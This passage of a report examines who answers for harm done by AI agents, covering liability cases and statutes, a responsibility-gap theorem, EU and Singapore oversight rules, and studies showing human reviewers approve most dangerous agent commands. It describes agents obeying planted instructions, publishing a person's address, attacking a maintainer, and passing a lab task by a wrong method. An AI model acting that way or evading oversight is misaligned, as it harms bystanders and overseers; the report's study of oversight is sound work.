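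These similar clauses apply to different situations. An owner on Moltbook brings an agent from outside and has at least chosen its instructions. X's clause covers features of X's own service, so a user may have to answer for software that X designed and runs. X's summary of the changes mentions no matching duty for the company. According to the summary, most users outside Europe must bring disputes in Texas and, where the law permits, give up jury trials and class actions. Few people would hire a Texas lawyer to pursue a small loss on their own.

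In *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, Politico's Bambridge (2026) compared the British and American terms for Muse, Meta's AI agent for consumers, and found that Meta answers for more of the agent's mistakes in Britain. The agent presumably works much the same way in both countries. The difference probably comes from what each country's consumer law allows a company to disclaim, so such terms are a poor guide to who controls an agent.

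### Finding a person to sue

An injured person cannot sue the agent itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that American law treats AI systems as property, and that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying them personhood. A claimant must therefore connect the harm to a person or company, and can use several older rules written for cases where the immediate cause was someone or something other than the defendant.

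An owner who sends an agent out to post and buy things looks rather like an employer, who is liable for employees' negligence. But Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that English law bases this liability on a wrong by "another", a term that does not cover AI systems. Chambers suggests using non-delegable duties instead, which a person keeps even after handing the work to someone else. For instance, an employer who hires a contractor to maintain machinery still owes the staff a safe workplace.

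The law of agency makes a principal answer for what a representative does within the authority the principal gave. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman version of this rule. Enslaved people had no legal personhood, but a master could give them a fund to trade with. A master who ordered a transaction owed the full amount, while one who only supplied the fund owed at most its value. A modern equivalent might suit an agent that buys goods from a prepaid account. It would do little for the person whose address appeared online, because that harm doesn't depend on how much money was in the account.

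Under strict liability, people have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault, as keepers of dangerous animals commonly do when their animals injure someone. If a legislature treated AI agents the same way, the injured person would need to prove only that the defendant owned the agent and that the agent caused the harm. Matthias's responsibility gap would then no longer prevent compensation. The obvious objection is that a hobbyist who took every sensible precaution would pay as much as one who took none.

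Some existing rules give owners a reason not to monitor their agents. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent, CreatorBot, for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and did no copying. American law can hold people liable for contributing to an infringement, but only if they knew about it or deliberately avoided knowing, so the user's defence is stronger the less they knew. It can also hold people liable for an infringement that they had the "right and ability to supervise", but the user had no practical way to supervise the subordinate agents. The developer can defend itself too, by arguing that CreatorBot has many lawful uses.

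This problem is particular to copyright law. In ordinary negligence law, the test is whether the defendant took reasonable care, and starting an agent without limits and then ignoring it could itself be careless.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI was decided on negligence. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. It told him he could book a full-fare flight and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused him the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying.

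In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ruled for Moffatt. It found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The damages were 650.88 Canadian dollars (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*), and fees and other items brought the total to 812.02.

The description of Air Canada's chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, appears to be a tribunal's summary of the airline's argument, though it is often attributed to the airline itself. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a mailing list of legal scholars, reproduces the relevant paragraph of the decision. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from "agents, servants, or representatives including a chatbot", and did not explain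 why. The tribunal member rejected this argument, writing that "in effect" it made the chatbot a separate entity, and called it a remarkable submission. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, quotes a news report that attributes the tribunal's words to the airline.

This is one reason not to rely heavily on the case. Hedley (2024), in an earlier email to the same list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The facts were also simple, since the chatbot was on Air Canada's own website and gave information about Air Canada's own fares. On Moltbook, one person's agent uses another company's model to write on a site that belongs to Meta, and Meta tells readers not to rely on the result. A tribunal could not settle a dispute over such a post just by finding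 that a company is responsible for its own website.

The decision in Moffatt's case was based on negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have won. The case therefore gives firms a reason to supervise their software, but it doesn't guarantee compensation for everyone the software misleads.

### California bars one excuse

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

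The law is narrow. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, so the bill ruled out a possible future defence. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said it would not make that any easier.

The bill's opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, accepted its aim but feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this by stating that defendants may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The version before the committee in June 2025 had no such provision.

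Suppose the person whose address appeared online sues the agent's owner in California for negligence. Because the owner used AI, they cannot simply say that the agent did it. But they can argue that nothing in the instructions or the agent's past behaviour suggested it would publish an address, or that a stranger's post tricked the agent into it. If the court accepts that a careful owner would not have foreseen the agent publishing the address, the owner may win. The law therefore leaves part of Matthias's gap open, at least for negligence claims.

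Whether a platform operator falls under the law depends on which software caused the harm. Moltbook's founder used an AI moderator, so he could not have blamed it for a bad decision. If a member's agent had caused the harm, he could have argued that he had not developed, modified or used it.

### Tracing an agent's behaviour back to human choices

An owner's instructions may consist of only three harmless lines, which give a court little evidence of who was careless. Mukherjee and Chang propose looking at the agent's behaviour as well. Under their approach, Operational Agency, a court would treat three observable features of the software as indirect evidence about the people behind it. Goal-directedness would be evidence of intent, predictive processing of foresight, and safety architecture of the standard of care. The court would then graph how the people, companies and AI systems influenced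 one another, and use the graph to divide culpability among developers, those who adapted the model, those who deployed it and its users.

In the case of the published address, the court might first ask what goal the agent was pursuing. An instruction to attract attention regardless of the consequences would count against the owner. If the agent's logs showed that it had predicted the post would bring strangers to someone's door and had published it anyway, the court would ask who had set it up to disregard such predictions. It would also ask whether anyone had installed a filter for addresses, and who was in the best position to do so.

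Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction because the court would describe software as if it had aims and foresight. They do not want to give software rights or duties. The fiction is "permeable" because courts would look through it to the human choices behind the software.

A court could also ask whether a platform operator took reasonable care. People decide to open a site to agents and leave moderation to an untested AI model, and a careful operator might have decided otherwise. In negligence cases, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Based on the figures for Moltbook, 14 people could have read every post on an average day. Paying them would be expensive for a hobby project but cheap for Meta, so running the site without them could be reasonable for its first owner but negligent for Meta, its second.

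The approach depends on good records, which the owner or developer usually holds. It would also be expensive, because experts might spend weeks reconstructing what a chain of agents did. That expense makes sense after a serious injury but not for a claim as small as Moffatt's.

### The owner nobody can identify

All these rules assume that the injured person can find the owner. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer, and its owner was unknown. Neither strict liability nor California's new law would have helped him much at that point, because even with a strong claim he would have had nobody to sue.

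Moltbook's records could not reliably fill this gap, because few registered agents had a verified owner and an X account might not lead to a real person. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune that in the first weeks nobody could verify whether an agent or a person posing as one wrote a given post. A claimant might therefore also have blamed an owner for something a stranger wrote.

A legislature could make platform operators answer for any agent whose owner they cannot name. Operators would then have a strong reason to check owners' identities before letting agents in. The checks would also burden people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a dissident who uses an agent to publish. An agent that publishes on its own website might have no platform operator to check its owner's identity, though a hosting company could perhaps do so.

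### A theorem about sharing responsibility

Even when everyone's identity is known, dividing responsibility among them may be difficult. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and argue that it is sometimes mathematically impossible. They consider a group of people and AI agents who influence one another. A rule for dividing responsibility gives each member of the group, human or software, a share between 0 and 1 for each type of outcome. A legitimate rule must meet four axioms:

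- Attributability: a member can have a share only if its actions changed the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: a member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given what that member did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share must reach a fixed minimum, so that responsibility is not spread too thinly to matter.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

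The theorem also needs a measure of autonomy. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent does something its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. Tibebu and Shemtaga define it as 1 − *I*/*H*, where *H* is the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs and *I* is how much knowing the supervisor's beliefs reduces that uncertainty. An agent that has read hundreds of posts its owner never saw will tend to have high epistemic autonomy. They multiply executive by epistemic autonomy to get compound autonomy.

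They also define evaluative autonomy (having different goals from the supervisor) and social autonomy (contacting other agents unprompted). Neither affects the result, although one might expect social autonomy to matter most on a site like Moltbook.

The argument applies to mixed feedback loops, which contain at least one person and one AI agent. For example, an owner reads an agent's posts and edits its instructions, the agent posts differently, and the owner edits again. This loop has two members, the owner and the agent. C_min is the smallest mixed loop in a system, and |C_min| is the number of its members, counting both people and software.

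The proof concerns an outcome that only the members of this loop can affect. By attributability, nobody else can have a share. Tibebu and Shemtaga then argue that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a mixed loop. The foreseeability bound limits each share to the same figure, so all the shares together come to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to add up to 1. That is impossible whenever

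Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

For a loop of two, the threshold is 0.5. An agent with an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.7 has a compound autonomy of 0.56, which is over the threshold. The owner and the agent can each have at most 44 per cent of the responsibility, so 12 per cent belongs to nobody. The table gives the results for other agents in a loop of two.

| Executive autonomy | Epistemic autonomy | Compound autonomy | Owner's largest share | Largest total for both | Left over |
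|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 | none |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.02 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Larger loops have higher autonomy thresholds, about 0.67 for three members and 0.9 for ten, because more members can share responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of an invented trading firm with a loop of three, whose least autonomous agent scores 0.621 for autonomy. This is just under the threshold, so a small increase in its agents' autonomy would put the firm over it.

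### Does the theorem hold?

The weakest step is the limit on what each member can foresee. Suppose the two-member loop has only two types of outcome, harm and no harm. If nobody outside the loop can affect which type occurs, the limit of 0.44 should apply to both. But the owner's probabilities for harm and no harm must add up to 1, and two numbers no greater than 0.44 add up to at most 0.88. The limit therefore fails in this case, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

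The foreseeability bound has a related flaw in that it equates being able to foresee a harm with thinking it likely. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend, knowing that the chance of a crash is 2 per cent, and crashes. Under the bound, the driver could have at most 2 per cent of the responsibility. Most people and most courts would say that a known, avoidable 2 per cent risk was a good reason to stay in lane. On this definition, rare accidents leave responsibility unassigned even when no AI is involved.

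Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran computer experiments on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and every result matched the theorem. The match was guaranteed because they calculated the unassigned responsibility with the same formula that gives the threshold. They say that the experiments check only the model's internal consistency, and that someone still needs to measure autonomy in real systems.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that more auditing cannot solve the problem is also less striking than it sounds, because of how they define autonomy. If an audit helps an owner understand what an agent believes, the agent's epistemic autonomy falls by definition, so oversight that works in this way can never count as a counterexample.

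The axioms also don't match how courts assign responsibility, since the foreseeability bound excludes both strict liability and employers' liability. But none of the axioms restricts the model's separate function for remedies, so even if the theorem were sound, a legislature could make the owner pay for a victim's entire loss.

The theorem is in one respect too optimistic about human accountability. Software counts as a member and can have a share of the responsibility, so a rule may be legitimate even if it assigns nearly half to an agent that cannot pay or be punished. The second row of the table is not a problem under the theorem, even though the owner's share can be at most 51 per cent. If only the human share counted, a two-member loop would have a problem as soon as the agent had any compound autonomy.

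The theorem also doesn't cover loops made up entirely of machines, which are the central case in a society where every role is automated. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hospital example includes an AI system that recommends treatments and another that allocates resources, each influencing the other. They leave this loop out of the calculation because it contains no person. Agents on Moltbook that reply only to one another would be left out for the same reason. An owner who reads an agent's posts and corrects it creates a mixed loop, but one who never looks does not, so the theorem can reveal a problem only in the attentive owner's case.

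### Shared liability, and whether the gap matters

Tibebu and Shemtaga's solution is more useful than their threshold. They suggest assigning responsibility to groups as well as individuals, and point to joint and several liability as a legal precedent. Under this doctrine, when several defendants cause a single, indivisible harm, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then usually seek contributions from the rest. Courts have also held some members liable together in cases involving organisations run by code.

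Joint liability would help the victim when one person sets a trap and another person's agent recommends it, as could happen with the free AI offer on Moltbook. The victim could sue whichever person was easier to find, without first proving what share of the loss each caused. But that person may have contributed less to the loss. If the person who set the trap has disappeared, the owner of the agent that recommended it may have to pay for everything.

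Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are a serious problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga call them deflationists and cite Königs, who holds that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Many harms, such as storm damage, are nobody's fault, and insurance already pays for some of them. An insurance scheme for AI agents could pay a person harmed by an agent without anyone deciding who was to blame.

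This is a good way to cover victims' financial losses. But unlike a storm, an agent can be given new instructions, restricted in what it may do or taken offline. Compensation alone gives nobody a duty to find out why the agent recommended the trap or to stop it doing so again. A fund that pays every victim could even give owners less reason to be careful.

### Liability without control

An owner who must pay for an agent's post is accountable to a court in Bovens's sense, even if the owner had no chance to stop it. Whether this is fair or does any good depends on what the owner could have done earlier.

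Most owners have more control before an agent starts than while it is running. They choose how many agents to run, which accounts and files to connect, and whether to limit how often an agent posts. Owners on Moltbook have an average of 88 agents each, which is too many for anyone to review carefully, but they can choose to register fewer. Strict liability is especially suited to influencing how many agents an owner runs. Under a negligence rule, an owner who takes reasonable care with each agent has little reason to run fewer, but under strict liability each additional agent increases the damages the owner can expect to pay.

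An owner's incentive to supervise their agents depends on whether victims can find the owner and whether the owner can pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that an owner's three agents have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $50,000 loss, and that a daily review would prevent four-fifths of such losses. With full liability, the review saves the owner $400 a year on average. If each agent checks in every four hours, the review takes about three minutes a day, or 18 hours a year, so it is worthwhile for owners who value their time at less than about $22 an hour. If victims can identify the owner in only one case out of five, the saving falls to $80 a year, or a little over $4 an hour. An owner with only $10,000 to lose has the same weak incentive. Compulsory insurance would help where owners cannot pay, and insurers might insist on posting limits before covering an agent.

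An owner becomes a moral crumple zone when they take all the blame for harm that others had more control over. The model's developer decides how readily an agent follows a stranger's instructions, and the platform operator decides how fast agents may post and whether anyone moderates them. An individual owner can change neither. Moltbook's terms make owners solely responsible, even though, of the three, owners have the least influence over the site.

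A fairer rule would require the owner to compensate the injured person first, then let the owner recover part of the money from any company whose choices contributed to the harm. California's law leaves room for this because it lets defendants offer evidence of other people's fault. If Moltbook's moderator had featured the post with the address at the top of a board, the owner could pay the person it harmed and then ask Meta for a share. Meta would probably reply that the owner had agreed to be solely responsible.

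## Laws that require a human overseer, and how people do the job

Liability gives owners a reason to prevent harm but lets them choose the method. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, specifically requires that a person be able to oversee a system while it runs, but only if the Act classes the system as high-risk. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties.

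### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
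- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or a similar procedure.

The list overlaps with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Understanding and interpreting are forms of epistemic access, overriding and stopping require causal power, and the point about automation bias partly covers self-control. But no item concerns the overseer's intentions, so a manager whose bonus depends on never stopping the system could still meet every item.

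*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the list suits AI agents badly. The list assumes that a person can follow the system's behaviour as it happens, and that stopping or reversing that behaviour is technically possible. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has specified what should trigger it, and agents often meet situations that nobody anticipated. Rolling a system back requires a safe earlier state to return to, and no such state exists once others have copied a published address.

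Gardhouse and colleagues also read the law as not clearly requiring deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer. The deployer must monitor the system, suspend it if serious risks arise, and appoint competent overseers with the training and authority to act. A court might still require the deployer to carry out the specified measures, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which could include them. Article 14 also sets no standard for how often overseers must succeed.

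### When the duty applies, and to which systems

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring or border control, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

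The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the delay happened because both the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. The regulation also softened a duty that bears on oversight. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

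An agent-only forum would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, even after December 2027. For stand-alone systems, the Act lists eight high-risk areas of use, including employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Running or moderating a discussion site is not among them, although a separate EU law deals with appeals against automated moderation.

Individual agents on the forum might qualify as high-risk, for example if an employer used one to find and rank job candidates there. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other material suggests such uses are feasible. Classification is often difficult. In a study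 of 106 uses of AI cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent.

The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from the deployer's duties. Many owners on Moltbook were probably hobbyists, so the people closest to the agents would often have no duty under the Act to oversee them.

The rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models are more relevant to the problems of an agent society. These developers must assess systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice names loss of control as one of them. The code also lists collusion between AI systems and a model's ability to evade human oversight as possible sources of risk. Gardhouse and colleagues find little in it about ways to keep control of agents, such as emergency stops. They count 24 developers that have signed the code, but Meta has not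 signed it.

### Singapore's approach

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It covers agents whatever their use, so being a forum would not exempt a site like Moltbook. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and access before deploying it, add technical controls, equip users to act responsibly, and make people "meaningfully accountable". To make people accountable, they should divide responsibilities clearly among an agent's developers, deployers and users, decide when the agent needs a person's approval, such as before an irreversible action, and check periodically that this oversight still works.

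That last recommendation addresses something Article 14 leaves open, but the framework is voluntary and carries no penalty for organisations that ignore it. In Bovens's terms, the framework describes who should give an account but does not create a forum that can impose consequences. The EU's rules, by contrast, will be enforceable but will not cover most of what happens on an agent-only site.

### Right answers by the wrong method

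Both approaches depend on people being able to do the overseer's job. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists who were testing AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. They divide effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the system can do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because someone who cannot tell what an agent has done does not know when to pause it. A confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what the agent did, and in the systems they observed, builders mostly provided intervention and some control.

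In one task, an agent had to compare the speeds of fruit flies as a small light went on and off. The correct method was to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the group. The agent's final figures fell within the team's tolerance, so it appeared to have passed. The team had to review its procedure to discover that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The figures were close enough only because that fly happened to move at about the average speed.

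The lead researcher had a quick visual check for another task, labelling when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their plotted positions did not, something had gone wrong. This check uses expertise efficiently, but it can't catch everything. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs would still alternate on the graph, so the check would miss the error.

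Complete records can still take a long time to review. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer a trivia question: of the American cities where presidents were born, which two are farthest apart? The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read.

The laboratory is close to a best case for human oversight, because the reviewers were specialists who knew what a good answer looked like and could run the task again. An owner who finds in the morning that their agent spent the night on Moltbook has none of these advantages.

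### How developers supervise their agents

Software developers have the most practice at supervising agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked through a plan with it, often breaking a large task into pieces small enough to test. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning without being prompted. One reason may be that the tasks were short. Another is that correcting an agent halfway through often failed; one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the instructions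 and start again.

Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time trying to change a font size. The developers therefore took shortcuts. Some took the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the agent's summary, or trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit".

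Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and for a prototype they probably are. People also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. A developer working on a large shared system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. The sample is small, unusually skilled and well resourced, so it can't show how common each habit is. Still, the findings suggest that expertise alone will not produce the continuous monitoring that Article 14 seems to call for.

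### Approving without looking

Coding agents have commonly asked for permission before running a command, which in principle gives the user control over each action. Figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cast doubt on how well this works. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 per cent of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

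Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of them. Better evidence of how carefully people review requests comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

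Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, which helps to explain why companies increasingly use AI to supervise AI. The testers caught only six commands that the automated check let through, so using both on every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

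Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default in place of permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer whose company's customer database was at stake might have read more carefully. Even so, the testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and if that rate tripled they would still approve most of them.

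People do better when they have something substantial to judge. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. A law requiring approval of every action could therefore make oversight worse by using up people's attention on trivial decisions. Reviewing plans also has limits, because an agent can depart from a good plan, and the fruit-fly error arose during execution.

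### Does overseeing wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the job itself causes the decline, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine work that kept up their skills. People who oversee an agent that is usually right get little practice at noticing its mistakes.

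They add that poor oversight could affect how later agents are trained. Suppose a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary reads well. If the developer counts approvals as successes when training the next model, the training will favour summaries that are easy to approve, which gives the reviewer even less reason to look closely.

The evidence for a short-term decline is good, and Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it. The evidence that people who supervise agents lose skill permanently is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on studies of other activities, such as essay writing. Samir Passi, one of Mitchell's co-authors, also co-wrote the laboratory and developer studies, so the three works are not fully independent.

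Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is still unfolding. Their proposed remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. A person who benefits when the output is approved should not be allowed to approve it, which would address the reviewer's intentions, a matter Article 14 leaves out.

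Their most useful proposal is probably to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches five out of twenty, the detection rate in Manheim and Homewood's formula is about 25 per cent, and the organisation learns this before a real failure. As Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge of such monitoring generally, it is also workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results for other purposes.

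### Green's case against oversight rules

A law that requires human oversight may be worse than useless if people cannot do the job. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He held that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that promising it makes the use of faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable while letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to the human overseer.

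The second failure explains why a weak safeguard can do harm. Suppose a city agrees to buy an unreliable program for detecting benefit fraud only because the vendor promises that an official will check each accusation. If the official confirms nearly all of them, the safeguard has led the city to buy a program it would otherwise have rejected, and the official has become a moral crumple zone, the person blamed for the program's errors.

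Green's alternative moves the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision, and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it proposes. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved its case. A safeguard that consists of asking people for permission would have difficulty meeting this standard, because in the best available test people refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

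The EU's rules resemble part of this proposal because providers must assess a high-risk system before selling it. Gardhouse and colleagues note that providers mostly do this assessment themselves, which is very different from public review.

Green was writing about government decisions, where an agency can often test a program on past cases. Agents are harder to test because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Green's standard could therefore keep most agents out of use, which is defensible for decisions about someone's benefits or liberty. A discussion site could meet a lighter version of the standard. Before admitting a million agents, the operator could plant a few hundred harmful posts among the first thousand agents' posts and publish the share that its reviewers caught.

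### Whether to build agents that need no overseer

Mitchell and Ghosh had taken a stronger position in 2025 in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a paper written with two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face. They argue that the risks to people grow with each degree of control people hand over. The most autonomous agent on their scale can write and run its own code without constraints set by people. They accept partly autonomous agents if people keep some control.

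The main practical reply is that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. Gardhouse and colleagues make this point even though they want stronger regulation. Anthropic's data give some idea of the cost. Among its business customers, users of the automated check submitted about 25 per cent more code changes, though they chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway.

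The argument that oversight takes too much time is strong against approving every action but much weaker against other controls, such as a spending limit, which takes a minute to set. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from an agent's capability. A developer can build a highly capable agent that still has to ask before it publishes anything about a named person. Most owners should get few such requests, so they might actually read them.

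The 2025 paper's position is harder to apply to a society of agents than to a single agent. Each agent on a forum could have an owner, a spending limit and a stop button, and so not be fully autonomous, even though nobody controlled what the agents did together.

### Article 14 on a site without people

If a legislature extended Article 14 to agent-only sites and an operator appointed a small team of outside overseers, the team could meet some of the duties, mostly where the operator controls the software.

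| Duty | What the team could do | What would remain out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Test the AI moderator and read samples of posts | Thousands of agents whose owners can change their instructions at any time |
| Resist automation bias | Work short shifts and look for planted errors | Independent judgement of posts that the moderator never flags |
| Interpret the output | Read most individual posts | Private languages, and harm that builds up across many agents |
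| Disregard or reverse | Restore a wrongly deleted post or remove a bad one | Anything that agents have already copied or acted on elsewhere |
| Stop | Switch off the site or block an agent's key | Agents still running on their owners' computers |

The duty to disregard or reverse output changes most when every participant is an agent. Article 14 fits a process in which software recommends and a person decides, as when a manager gets a ranked list of job applicants. The manager can ignore the list, and nothing happens until they act. On an agent-only site, the readers are also software, so when one agent recommends a malicious download, another may install it within seconds, with no person in between to disregard the advice.

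The operator could restore that interval by holding certain posts, such as those containing commands or street addresses, until a person had read them. Reviewers could manage the rate of malicious posts Moltbook saw in its first weeks if a filter could pick them out without too many false alarms. If an agent tried to post someone's address, the delay would help that person more than a right to reverse the post afterwards.

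Article 14 requires a stop button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Moltbook's operators were able to shut the site down, but closing a forum does not make its members safe. An agent that has saved a stranger's instruction in its memory file can go on following it while the forum is offline. The forum's operator cannot access that file. The agent's owner can, but may not know that the instruction is there.

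Singapore's recommendation to assign responsibility is the easiest to carry out without human members or moderators. Before the society opens, the operator could name one person to answer for the moderation software and another for changes to the rules, and require each agent to have an identified owner. Whether it would be fair to blame those people would depend on the powers they were given. A person named as responsible for moderation who couldn't hold back a post or slow the agents down would be as powerless as Ofqual's advisory group.

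## Meta: replacing human moderators and reviewers with AI

Most of the billions of users on Facebook and Instagram are people who notice when one of their posts disappears. Meta, which runs both sites and owns Moltbook, has long used software to find posts that break its rules. In 2026 it began replacing human reviewers with software for many decisions. It had already planned to automate most of its internal checks on new products, which are part of the sites' governance.

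### From a single post to a new rule

Suppose a journalist in Brussels posts a video report in Moroccan Arabic about a bombing. Software scans the post for signs that it breaks Meta's Community Standards, and other users may report it. Software or a reviewer then decides whether to leave it up, remove it or show it to fewer people. If Meta removes the post, it notifies the journalist, who can usually appeal. When enough appeals of this kind succeed, Meta's policy staff may realise that a rule against praising terrorists is catching news reports, and rewrite it.

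Software took over much of the detection first. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that AI flagged 99 per cent of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content that Facebook removed, and did so before any person saw it. By early 2024, software also made the vast majority of moderation decisions on large platforms, according to *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), a Verfassungsblog article by Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman. Facebook still had about 15,000 moderators.

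| Step | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mostly software, plus reports from users | The same, with more capable language models |
| Decision | Software made most decisions and people made the rest | Language models have taken over about half of the reviews people used to do |
| Notice to the user | Software | Software, with an AI assistant to explain the removal |
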